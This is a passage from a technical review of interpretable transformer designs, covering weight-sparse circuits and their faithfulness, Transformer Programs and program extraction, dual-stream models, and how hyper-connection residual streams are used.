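Part of the factor of 16 follows from the main measure of circuit size, which is the number of edges. In a dense model, a neuron has an edge to every stream channel in the circuit, whether or not the weight matters. If a circuit keeps 30 channels and 10 neurons that read them, a dense model has 300 edges between them, while a sparse model might have 15.

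### How the model closes a string

A Python string that opens with a double quote must close with a double quote, and likewise for single quotes. In one task, the model sees code containing an opening (" or (' and must choose between ") and '). Gao and colleagues traced the circuit through individual channels:

1. The opening token receives its starting vector, which differs for the two kinds of quote.
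2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward block turn this vector into two signals. Channel 985 is positive for either kind of opening quote. Channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.
3. Head 82 in attention layer 10 uses channel 985 to find the quote and channel 460 as the information to copy.
4. The head writes the copied signal at the last position. A positive signal leads to ") and a negative one to ').

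Suppose that channel 985 holds 1 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens, and that the head multiplies it by a query of 5. The quote then gets an attention weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 20) = 0.88. If channel 460 holds 1 at a double quote, −1 at a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head copies 0.88 for a double quote and −0.88 for a single quote.

The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components (the two neurons, the matched query and key channel, and the value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of these. The three questions about a module have short answers here. The neurons respond to opening quotes, they write to known channels, and the nonzero weights show every later unit that reads those channels. In a dense model, nearly every later unit would read them.

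Because of the other 32 edges, the description may be incomplete for other text. Gao and colleagues checked one node, which writes the head's output to channel 83, on their whole training distribution. It was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it was unusually clean, and found that some of the circuit's nodes are less consistent.

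They also checked the claim that the head's query is constant. Fixing the query at one value everywhere raised the loss by 0.000026 nats, while removing it raised the loss by 0.000147 nats. A constant therefore explains most of the query's effect on ordinary text but leaves about 18% unexplained.

### Circuits with more outside connections

Two harder tasks show how quickly the number of outside connections can grow. In the first, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. Opening brackets write to three channels. One head averages this signal over the text so far and writes the result, a measure of nesting depth, to channel 1249. A later head acts only if the depth is high enough, and its output leads the model to close the list with two brackets.

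If this explanation is correct, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Two opening brackets produce an average signal of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100 tokens, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket produces in a 10-token text. Gao and colleagues found that when they made nested lists long enough, the full, unpruned model wrongly chose a single bracket, and so did dense models of similar capability.

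But the six channels in this circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers also left out attention channels and neurons with another 1,217 edges. In the second task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and the seven attention channels involved have 100 edges. Gao and colleagues think either circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. They chose all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

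The bracket circuit also shows that modules can share a residual channel even when their weights are sparse. A head in the next attention layer writes nearly the same depth signal to channel 1249, so the value there sums at least two writes. The researchers dropped the second write from their diagram and enlarged the first to compensate. They justified this by showing that the second write is almost a fixed multiple of the first, which required examining both layers.

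### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

A pruned circuit describes what a model does after most of its nodes stop responding to the input. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) investigates whether it also describes the intact model. Drori trained one dense and three sparse models, each with two layers, on simple stories. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model, even when Drori counted nodes instead of edges. On the third task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

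The circuits looked easy to interpret, but some performed tasks that there was no reason for the original model to perform. Drori looked for a circuit that continues "leo went to the woods," with "is" and "rita went to the woods," with "when", based only on whether the name is male or female. Pruning found one with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. A circuit for the sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

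Pruning can create such behaviour by removing one of two effects that cancel. If one node adds 2 to the score of "when" after a female name and another subtracts 2, the intact model has no preference for "when", but deleting the second node produces one. Pruning searches for deletions that lower the task loss, so it will tend to find deletions like this.

Drori also found circuits that solved a real task differently from the original model. In one case, an attention head in the original model attended strongly to the name in the sentence, while its pruned version attended equally to every token. The pruned version still worked because its remaining value channels responded almost only to names. Other nodes changed their meaning, including one that was positive on male names in the original model and negative on female names in the pruned one.

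The pruned circuits differed most seriously from the intact model on new inputs. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the next word should be "him", referring to the first name. Drori pruned with examples whose two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The intact model chose correctly 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it must have relied largely on the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that almost always failed on same-gender names.

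Normalisation may explain part of this, as it does when researchers remove a single head. Deleting many nodes shortens the stream vector, so the final normalisation enlarges what is left. When Drori held the normalisation factors at their original values, the circuits needed for the same accuracy were much larger. These larger circuits handled same-gender names better in one model but worse in another, so normalisation is not the whole explanation.

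Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but not necessarily the sparse training. The replication also differed from the original by setting deleted nodes to zero instead of their average value. This usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori now suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones. The circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed about 100 more nodes. One commenter replied that zeroing had generally produced larger circuits in their own experiments, and the reason for these opposite results is unexplained. Another proposed a stricter test, which should catch circuits that depend on a convenient cancellation. In this test, an adversary chooses which of the supposedly irrelevant nodes to delete so as to make the circuit fail.

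Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not meet the strictest standards. If a node is irrelevant, its value should be replaceable with any value it takes on ordinary text without affecting the result, and they found this test much harder to pass than freezing the node at its average. Drori's objections most weaken the average factor of 16, which depends entirely on pruning. They weaken the hand-checked circuits less, because some of the evidence for those comes from intact models. For example, one of these circuits predicted how the full model fails on long lists, which an artefact of pruning would be unlikely to do.

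A circuit can also look different depending on how researchers extract and compare it. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained models to predict steps in short logical proofs, then compared the circuits of a dense model with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero. The two shared many of their top ten attention heads, but this overlap fell sharply when the researchers chose at random among heads with tied scores. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes close to what chance would produce.

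### Explaining single weights on ordinary text

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started from individual weights rather than from a task. They set a nonzero weight in a feed-forward block to zero and recorded where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed most. From those passages, a language model wrote up to 100 short programs, each a possible rule for when the weight matters.

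To test a rule f, they removed the weight everywhere except at the tokens that f selects. With L₀ for the intact model's loss, L for the loss without the weight and L_f for the loss when the weight acts only where f applies, they defined

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L − L₀).

A recovery of 1 means that the weight matters only where the rule applies. In the reverse test, the weight acts only where the rule does not apply. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule recovers at least 75% of the effect, the reverse recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to no more than half of all tokens. For one weight in the sparse code model of Gao and colleagues, the rule "the token is 'import' or 'from'" recovered the entire effect.

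The strictest version of the test required a rule to work reliably across ten new samples of text. The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

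The abstract of an earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The stricter test lowered all the rates but increased the ratio between sparse and dense models. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, which Drori built with the same basic architecture. The absolute rates are less certain, since they varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules.

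Part of the gap may arise because a dense model spreads its behaviour over many more weights, so removing one usually changes little, and a small effect is hard to describe. Even in the sparse models, only about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed the strictest test. But the rules can include only specific tokens and their neighbours, so a weight that responds to something like "a person's name" would fail even if its role were clear.

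Individual weights can reveal structure that a neuron's label omits. One neuron in the sparse code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter mainly for one-digit numbers, others for two- or three-digit numbers. A neuron in the sparse story model responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its input weights raise its activation on those verbs, while others lower it on verbs of thought, such as "believed".

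For one weight in the string-closing circuit, the best rule based only on the current token scored −0.98, far worse than no explanation. A rule that could also use the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. The context matters because the same quote mark can open or close a string.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that their rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rules also depend on the rest of the network, because the researchers find them by removing a weight and measuring the final output. Each rule therefore combines the weight's activation condition with its downstream effect. A change elsewhere in the model could make a rule wrong, as with the filters for interference weights.

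### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense models of similar capability. Much of this inefficiency comes from hardware, because graphics processors multiply matrices quickly by moving large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not fit that pattern. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for dense matrix multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Many neurons also stop responding altogether during training, which wastes more computation.

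Making weights sparser also trades capability for interpretability. When Gao and colleagues reduced the number of nonzero weights in a model of fixed total size, circuits became smaller but the loss on ordinary text rose. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. But they could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, Barez and colleagues still listed unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations.

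Models with a larger share of nonzero weights are easier to train, but they restrict the stream much less. Sheng and Fu trained models with about 416 million weights, of which 25% to 90% are zero in the sparse versions. Even with 90% zeros, a neuron reads about 205 of the 2,048 channels on average, so it can still receive signals from many earlier units.

Gao and colleagues propose using sparse models to explain dense ones, since they do not expect anyone to build sparse frontier models. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse model together with linear maps that translate between its stream and that of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change into the dense model's stream, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second example, about whether a line of code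 should end in a colon, worked less well.

They also suggest combining sparse weights with experts. Because only some experts run on each token, such a model might be able to use more nonzero weights without mixing unrelated functions. It would limit both when an expert runs and which parts of the stream it can use. They have not trained such a model.

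## Giving modules their own places to write

Sparse weights limit how many units use each coordinate of the stream, but two heads could still write the same signal to channel 1249. A stricter design gives every module its own part of the stream to write to, so no two writes mix. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) trains small transformers of this kind. The models learn from data as usual, and a fixed procedure then converts each one into Python code that computes the same outputs.

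### Named variables and private addresses

A Transformer Program keeps a list of named variables for each token. Each variable takes one of k values, and the residual stream stores it as k numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Every variable has its own block of coordinates.

An attention head reads three variables, one each for its query, its key and the value it copies. Learned gates pick them and ignore the rest of the stream. The head's output then becomes a new variable:

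new x = [x ; h(x)],

where the semicolon means that the numbers in h(x) follow those in x. This is the same as ordinary addition if the new block holds zeros beforehand and only this head writes there. A model that starts with two variables, the token and its position, and has L layers of H heads ends with a stream of

(2 + LH)k

dimensions.

The modules are also simple. A head pairs each query value with exactly one key value, attends to the nearest position that has this key, and copies one variable from there. If no position matches, it attends to the first token. The basic feed-forward module reads two variables and writes one, so a table with k² rows describes it completely. Gradient descent cannot adjust yes-or-no choices directly, so Friedman and colleagues trained probabilities over the choices and gradually pushed each set towards a single option.

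One of their example models has two layers with one head each. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the model must output the number that followed that letter earlier. For the input "b3c4a3c", the answer is 4. With k = 10, the final stream has 40 dimensions: ten each for the token, the position, the first head's output and the second head's output.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
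|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 | c |
| First head writes | start marker | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 |

The first head copies the previous token. At position 7, the second head uses the current token, "c", as its query and the first head's variable as its key. It finds a match at position 4, where that variable is "c", and copies the token there, "4". The learned program made no errors on held-out sequences.

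A reader can tell from the first head's code which position the head attends to and what it writes. To find out which later modules use the result, the reader has to check those modules' gates and the weights of the final classifier, which reads every variable. This involves searching a list, whereas an ordinary transformer would require experiments.

Modules with private addresses still depend on each other. If the first head copied the token from two places back, the second head would find "c" at position 5 and return "a", even though its code had not changed. But the second head's input has a name and a fixed meaning, like a function's argument.

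### What the programs can do

Friedman and colleagues tested seven algorithmic tasks on inputs of at most 8 tokens, or 16 for two bracket-matching tasks. The best programs got more than 99% of tokens right on five tasks, including sorting and reversing a string. The worst result was 76%, on listing the tokens in order of frequency. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap widened with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, reaching more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

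Training seems to be a bigger obstacle than the design. A correct program for reversing a string needs only two layers with one head each, but two-layer models trained from random starting points got only about 24% of tokens right on strings of up to 16 tokens. When the researchers set the heads' choices and the feed-forward module's inputs by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the third reached 81%.

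They also trained programs on short pieces of ordinary text. The simple baselines in the table use individual words without their context.

| Task | Transformer Program | Standard transformer | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in news (F1, %) | 76.1 | 70.5 | 66.2 |
| Topic of a question (accuracy, %) | 85.6 | 88.6 | 74.8 |
| Sentiment of a film review (accuracy, %) | 77.9 | 77.2 | 77.8 |
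| Subjective or objective sentence (accuracy, %) | 93.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Topic of a news item (accuracy, %) | 90.8 | 91.7 | 89.6 |

The programs compete well with small standard transformers here. But counting words works about as well as either model on the last three tasks, so we can't learn much from these results about whether private addresses would support more complicated language processing.

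Readable modules can also form a program that is hard to understand. In one sorting program, a head looks for a 1 from positions near the start of the sequence and for a 4 from later positions. The rule is clear, but its role in sorting makes sense only alongside the other heads' rules. The best sorting program was 1,503 lines long, or 635 after automatic simplification, although a human-written solution needs only two layers and one head.

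### One number per module

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shrinks each address to a single number. In its Discrete Transformer, a head copies one number from one position, and each small feed-forward module usually reads two numbers and writes one. After training, the researchers test which copying rule fits each head and search for a formula that fits each feed-forward module. The extracted programs scored 100% on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, but only 2% on one physics task. For deciding whether two bits differ, the program simplified to x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which is exactly right.

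Private addresses make duplicated work easy to spot. In the program that adds the last two numbers, two heads copy the same earlier number, and the output gives one copy a weight of 1.00 and the other 0.01. In a shared stream, the two heads' contributions would appear only as a sum.

But the addresses do not determine which module does which job. To find the larger of two numbers, the model normally learns to compute x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) in a feed-forward module. When Zhang and colleagues trained it without feed-forward modules, an attention head learned to pick out the larger number instead. Computation moved between modules much as it did in Smithline and Mascioli's models, which had an ordinary residual stream.

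Each head copies from only one position, so a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

### Extracting programs from ordinary transformers

Some ordinary transformers also contain short programs. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extracted them from small models with a standard shared stream. (RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward layers. It also inspired Transformer Programs.)

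Their method separates the writes by calculation. Because the stream is a sum, the researchers can follow each route by which information about tokens or positions reaches a layer, and give each route its own variable. The connections between variables are products of weight matrices, like virtual weights. For example, if the columns of E are the tokens' starting vectors, and Q and K are a first-layer head's query and key matrices, then

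EᵀQᵀKE

contains one attention score for every pair of tokens. The resulting program is exactly equivalent to the model, provided that a fixed linear map can replace each normalisation.

The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. In the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer model became a 56-line program and a four-layer model became a program of 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then removed whatever had little effect on the output, which left three lines of each program. These lines compute how often each character occurs and use the frequencies as the output scores.

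Huang and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if the program's predictions matched the model's on at least 90% of inputs. Success depended strongly on whether the model could handle inputs longer than those it had trained on. Where models could, the method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 artificial languages. It failed on the three tasks and three languages where models could not. The researchers suggest that these models rely on more entangled mechanisms.

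The extracted program for copying a string without repeated tokens uses the same two steps as the Transformer Program traced above. So a model with a shared stream can still have a simple explanation. But the explanation covers the whole model, and its variables correspond to routes, so the output of one head can split into several variables. Finding the three important lines among 16 million also required measuring the whole model's output. Each of these models learned a single artificial task, and the researchers think an entire language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, although parts of it might.

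### How much space private addresses need

Transformer Programs can give every module an address because they have few modules. Qwen3-30B-A3B shows how quickly the space runs out. According to Qwen, its developer, the model has 48 layers with 128 experts each, which makes

48 × 128 = 6,144 experts.

The residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. Giving each expert just one private dimension would require three times that width, not counting the model's 1,536 attention heads. With one dimension, an expert could vary only the strength and sign of what it writes. An expert now has 768 neurons, so it can write in up to 768 dimensions. Giving every expert that many private dimensions would require about 4.7 million in total.

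With sparse routing, only 8 experts per layer, or 384 in total, run on a given token. Designers could therefore save dimensions by reserving 384 blocks, one for each expert that runs, instead of a block for every expert in the model. The present stream would have room for five dimensions per block, with 128 left over for the starting vector and all the heads. But a block would hold different experts' writes on different tokens, and a later module would need information about which expert had filled it.

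Another compromise is to give each expert a direction that is nearly orthogonal to the others. Ordinary training already produces some subspaces that are close to orthogonal. The bound given earlier on unwanted virtual weights implies that 6,144 directions in 2,048 dimensions must have a root-mean-square overlap of at least 0.018. These small overlaps add up when many experts write at once. If 384 experts each write with strength 1 and a random sign, a module that reads one expert's direction receives that expert's write plus a typical error of about 0.35.

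A wider stream also makes the modules larger, because an expert that reads all of a stream three times as wide needs three times as many read weights. Transformer Programs avoid this growth by letting each module read only two or three variables, which would be a severe restriction for an expert that now reads 2,048 coordinates.

### Two streams that most modules read as one

Kerce and Fox separate writes by type of module, which needs far less space. In their Dual-Stream Transformer, attention writes to a "token stream" t and feed-forward blocks write to a "context stream" e. (Hyper-connections, another design with several streams, let each module write to all of them.) At the start, t holds the token's starting vector and e is zero. Each layer then computes

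t′ = t + Attn(N(t + e), t)

e′ = e + FFN(N(t′ + e)),

where N is normalisation, carried out separately on each head's share of the coordinates. The queries, the keys and the feed-forward block all use the sum of the two streams. Only the values, the content that attention copies, come from t alone. The final prediction uses the sum again.

Separate writing makes no difference to a module that reads the sum, because the module receives the same kind of total as in an ordinary transformer. Researchers could also keep separate running totals for attention and feed-forward blocks in any existing model by recording what each module writes.

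The restriction on values is a more substantial change, because attention can no longer copy a feed-forward block's output from one position to another. Apart from normalisation, t is therefore always a linear mixture of the tokens' starting vectors, and feed-forward blocks can affect it only by changing the attention weights. This makes it easier to describe what a head writes, but where the head attends still depends on everything that earlier modules wrote.

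For maximum transparency, Kerce and Fox recommend a variant in which t never changes, so heads always copy from the original tokens. But attention and feed-forward blocks then both write to e, so their writes are no longer separate.

The design can also limit mixing between heads. It divides the coordinates into one channel per head and offers four kinds of map for the values and outputs. The weight counts below are for eight channels of 64 dimensions.

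| Kind of map | What each channel can receive | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its own content, unchanged | 0 |
| Independent | Any linear mixture of its own coordinates | 32,768 |
| Kronecker | A weighted sum of whole channels | 64 |
| Dense | Any linear mixture of all coordinates | 262,144 |

With Kronecker mixing, channel k receives Σₕ Wₖₕxₕ, where xₕ is the content of channel h and each Wₖₕ is a single number. The 64 numbers form a table of how strongly each channel feeds each other channel. An independent map can swap two coordinates within a channel, which a Kronecker map cannot do, so the four options do not quite form the hierarchy that Kerce and Fox present, in which each option includes the one before.

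They trained six-layer models on school teaching materials. They give the models' size as 29 million parameters in some places and about 23 million in another. The validation loss was 2.42 with dense mixing throughout, 2.48 with Kronecker mixing in attention, and 2.62 with independent mixing everywhere. If the losses are in nats, switching from dense to independent mixing lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 18%.

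These figures don't include the increase in loss from adding a second stream, because even the dense model had two. In a separate comparison with Kronecker mixing, the loss rose about 3%, from 2.58 with one stream to 2.67 with two.

### Whether separation made the models easier to interpret

To test whether the streams do different jobs, Kerce and Fox removed each one from a trained model. The loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream. This shows only that the model uses both streams, though Kerce and Fox take it as confirmation that the two have separate functions. The token stream contains the starting vector, so removing that stream also hides the identity of the current token.

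In another test, replacing the token stream with the vectors of random tokens raised the loss by 28%. The paper says this did more damage than removing the stream, but its figures show that it did less, so the result does not support the paper's conclusion that the model needs the stream's specific learned structure more than it needs non-zero values.

The paper's other main measure of structure, how much the heads' attention patterns differ, rose from 0.42 to 0.85 as the number of heads grew from 4 to 16, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. But two heads can attend to different places without either having a function that anyone can describe. Most of the paper's evidence concerns separation and its drawbacks, and none of it tests whether a description of a module predicts what the module does.

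In *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox (2026) ran a more direct test on related models trained on children's stories. In "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it", the word "it" should refer to the key, whichever object comes first. They switched off the heads whose attention depended most on the order of the objects. If order and meaning have separate mechanisms, attention should still favour the key. The table shows the change in that preference as Cohen's d, the average change divided by the spread of the results.

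| Model | Validation loss | Heads switched off | Change in preference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1.81 | 3 | −0.298 |
| Fixed token stream, independent attention | 1.91 | 7 | −0.158 |
| Fixed token stream, independent attention and feed-forward | 2.10 | 5 | −0.672 |

The middle model changed least, which Kerce and Fox interpret as evidence that its mechanisms are separate. But the model with the most separation changed most, although in their abstract they attribute the largest change to "entangled baselines".

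The small change in the middle model gives little basis for claiming that its handling of meaning survived intact. Its average preference for the key, measured as a difference in attention weight, started at only 0.0058 and fell to 0.0008, a loss of 86%. The most separated model started with a larger preference and lost 66% of it.

The pronoun tests gave some evidence of specialised heads. In the middle model, one head attended most strongly to the right noun in 48.3% of the tests, compared with 46.9% for the best head in the standard transformer. The clearer difference was that the middle model's best heads clustered in two neighbouring layers, which makes them easier to find. Kerce and Fox report no such specialisation in a fourth model, which had the fixed token stream but unrestricted mixing between heads. The extra stream was not enough by itself, so any benefit seems to depend on limiting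 how the heads mix information.

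## Models with several parallel residual streams

The Dual-Stream Transformer fixes in advance which type of module writes to which stream. In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) left this choice to training. Their models keep several residual streams for each token, and every layer learns how much to read from and write to each one. A later version already runs in large models, including the family that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes. If training gave the streams separate functions, a researcher could inspect a module by looking only at the streams it uses.

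### Reading, writing and mixing

With hyper-connections, a token's state is a table X with n rows, one for each stream of d numbers. A sublayer F, which is either the whole attention part or the whole feed-forward part of a layer, updates the table as follows:

u = pX

new X = AX + qᵀF(u)

The n read weights in p combine the streams into a single input vector u. The n write weights in q set how much of the output each stream receives. The n × n mixing matrix A passes information between streams. With one stream and all the weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual update.

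Each stream starts as a copy of the token's initial vector, and Zhu and colleagues add the streams together before the final prediction. In most versions, p, q and A vary from token to token because they depend partly on what the streams currently contain.

Suppose two streams hold one number each, 4 and 2. Let p = (0.75, 0.25) and q = (0.5, 1.5), and let A keep 90% of each stream and move 10% to the other.

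1. The sublayer reads 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 2 = 3.5. Suppose it outputs 2.
2. Mixing changes the first stream to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 and the second to 2.2.
3. Writing adds 0.5 × 2 to the first stream and 1.5 × 2 to the second, which leaves 4.8 and 5.2.

The mixing step keeps the total at 6, because A has no negative entries and each of its rows and columns sums to 1. *mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) imposes this condition on every mixing matrix and is named after the resulting method, manifold-constrained hyper-connections. Without this condition, small changes in scale multiply with depth. If the mixing matrix at each of 80 sublayers enlarges the signal by 10%, the signal grows about 2,000 times overall. In a 27-billion-parameter model with unconstrained mixing, Xie and colleagues measured amplification of up to 3,000 times, and the loss suddenly rose around training step 12,000. With four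 streams, mHC avoids this and adds 6.7% to training time.

Both groups wanted better performance and stable training, not modules that are easier to inspect. Zhu and colleagues wanted to avoid a trade-off in where transformers apply normalisation. One placement makes the vectors in neighbouring deep layers very similar, and the other weakens the training signal that reaches early layers. Their version of OLMoE with four streams trained 1.8 times faster than the original. In tests on a dense model with about a billion parameters, a version with learned weights but only one stream did slightly worse than the ordinary design, so the gain required more than one stream.

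### Why no module gets a private stream

The read and write weights apply to a whole sublayer. In an MoE layer, the model adds up the experts' outputs before the write weights q distribute the sum across the streams, so all the experts write to the streams in the same proportions on any one token. The same is true of the heads in an attention layer. Adding more streams to this design therefore can't separate two experts in the same layer.

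Nor can it separate features within one write. Suppose a sublayer outputs the vector w, and let M be the product of the mixing matrices between it and a later sublayer with read weights p′. The later sublayer receives

(p′Mqᵀ)w = cw,

where c is a single number. Every virtual weight between the two sublayers is therefore c times what it would be with one stream. The model can weaken the connection or cut it, but it can't keep a wanted feature and drop an unwanted one that overlaps with it, because c scales both equally.

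Mixing the streams also makes it hard to cut connections between sublayers. If one sublayer writes only to the second stream and a later one reads only from the first, c is 0 without mixing. With the matrix from the example, c reaches (1 − 0.8¹⁰)/2 ≈ 0.45 after ten mixing steps.

A value of c near zero would still help someone inspecting a module, because it rules out a direct connection. In an ordinary transformer every c is 1. Zhu and colleagues calculated these values for a four-stream model and found that most layers relied on a few neighbouring layers and some of the earliest ones. One attention layer contributed so little to the feed-forward layer right after it that the two could almost have run in parallel. But these values are averages over text. On a particular token, c depends on what the streams contain, and therefore on what earlier modules wrote.

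### Whether one stream takes over

In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) trained four-stream models with about 120 million and 360 million parameters. In the smaller model, which they examined most closely, one stream soon supplied most of each sublayer's input and received most of its output. They suggest that a small early advantage reinforces itself, because a stream that receives more writes grows in magnitude and then contributes more to later reads.

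They also trained a crosscoder on all four streams and assigned each feature to the stream in which its vector was longest. From layer 4 onwards, most features went to the dominant stream. This count may exaggerate the concentration, because a feature present in all four streams counts only for the one where its vector is longest, and the dominant stream already has the longest vectors.

The mixing matrices stayed close to the identity after the first layers, so each stream mostly carried its own contents forward. Training the models with mixing switched off in five of every six layers hardly changed perplexity on text like the training data, although the larger model did about 8% worse on one other dataset. Using more streams spread the signal more widely, but the distribution was still far from even with 16 streams. Starting the copies with slightly different learned scales reduced the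 imbalance and improved perplexity from 26.2 to 25.7 in the smaller model.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model, uses its four streams differently. It is an MoE model with 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured how many streams a sublayer effectively uses by scaling its weights to add up to 1, then dividing 1 by the sum of their squares. Weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.9. Sublayers effectively used an average of 2.0 streams for reading and 1.8 for writing.

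The stream with the largest read weight changed with depth. It was stream 0 or 1 at 32 of the 44 sublayers in the first half, and stream 2 or 3 at 36 of the 42 in the second. Within a sublayer, about 90% of the tokens in an average text had the same top stream.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the trained model's weights without retraining it. When they removed a read or write weight, they scaled up the others to keep the total the same.

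| Change | Rise in perplexity | Change in average score on six benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the three largest read weights | 2.4% | −0.4 |
| Keep the three largest write weights | 2.7% | −0.1 |
| Keep the two largest read weights | 12.1% | −2.9 |
| Keep the two largest write weights | 14.0% | −6.6 |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% | 0.0 |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 41.4% | Not tested |
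| Same average mixing for every token in layers 0–21 | 0.2% | −0.3 |

A model with an effective count of two can still depend on the other two streams. Keeping only the two largest write weights lowered the score on grade-school mathematics problems from 96% to 58%, while the score on a broad knowledge test stayed at 85%. Someone who had checked only the knowledge test would have concluded that the smaller weights did nothing.

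The large effect of removing early mixing is also consistent with the small effect that Alimaskina and colleagues found. Their models could adapt during training to the absence of most of the mixing, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Flash had learned to rely on it.

The near-absence of mixing in the second half is the most useful result for inspection. Over a short distance, M is close to the identity and c is roughly p′qᵀ, which can be computed from the two sublayers' routing weights alone. Over longer distances, the small transfers add up. Zhao and colleagues report an average deviation that implies about 1.8% of each stream crosses to the others at every step, enough to move roughly half of a write out of its original stream over 42 sublayers. Even without mixing, those 42 sublayers would share four streams, so an average stream would hold the summed writes of many modules.

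Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, found "limited evidence of a dominant stream". They added four streams to OLMo-2-1B, froze its original weights and trained only the routing. To see which streams mattered, they switched off each stream's routing in turn and measured how much this changed the correct answer's lead over an incorrect one. The most important stream varied between prompts about grammar, capital cities, names and common phrases. On prompts the model completed with high confidence, the streams did not specialise, judging by the token each one predicted at each layer.

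The setup may explain part of the difference from Alimaskina and colleagues' findings. Oldenburg and colleagues began training with consecutive sublayers reading from different streams in rotation, which gave every stream a role from the start. The frozen modules had also been trained with a single stream, so they could not develop around a dominant one. The two studies also measured different things, and a stream can receive most of the writes without determining a particular answer. The fine-tuning result is therefore weak evidence against a dominant stream in models trained with several streams from the beginning.

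### Similar streams with different effects

Comparing the contents of parallel streams doesn't show whether they are interchangeable, because a stream's effect depends on what later sublayers read. Suppose two streams hold identical vectors, but every later sublayer reads only the first. Then only the first changes the output when removed.

Some similarity measures also ignore differences that matter to a module reading the stream. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares which tokens have similar vectors in each stream. If one stream is a rotated copy of another, CKA is at its maximum of 1, but a module that reads a fixed direction would receive different values from the two. Low similarity doesn't show that a stream is important, either. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, even streams with small routing weights held distinct vectors, and deleting the smallest weight had little effect.

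Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested streams by intervention. They trained a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters, set two streams to zero at one layer, and measured how far the predictions moved, using the KL divergence between the original and changed probabilities. They then restored one of the two streams and calculated

recovery = 1 − (divergence with one stream missing) / (divergence with both missing).

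They kept the mixing matrices at their values from the intact run. The averages over layers were:

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84% | 59% |
| 0 and 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 0 and 3 | 71% | 66% |
| 1 and 2 | 58% | 81% |
| 1 and 3 | 67% | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 73% | 72% |

Streams 1 and 3 were fairly similar by CKA, but restoring stream 3 recovered much more than restoring stream 1. In every pair that included stream 1, restoring it recovered less than restoring the other stream. These comparisons are valid because both figures in each row are measured against the same joint damage.

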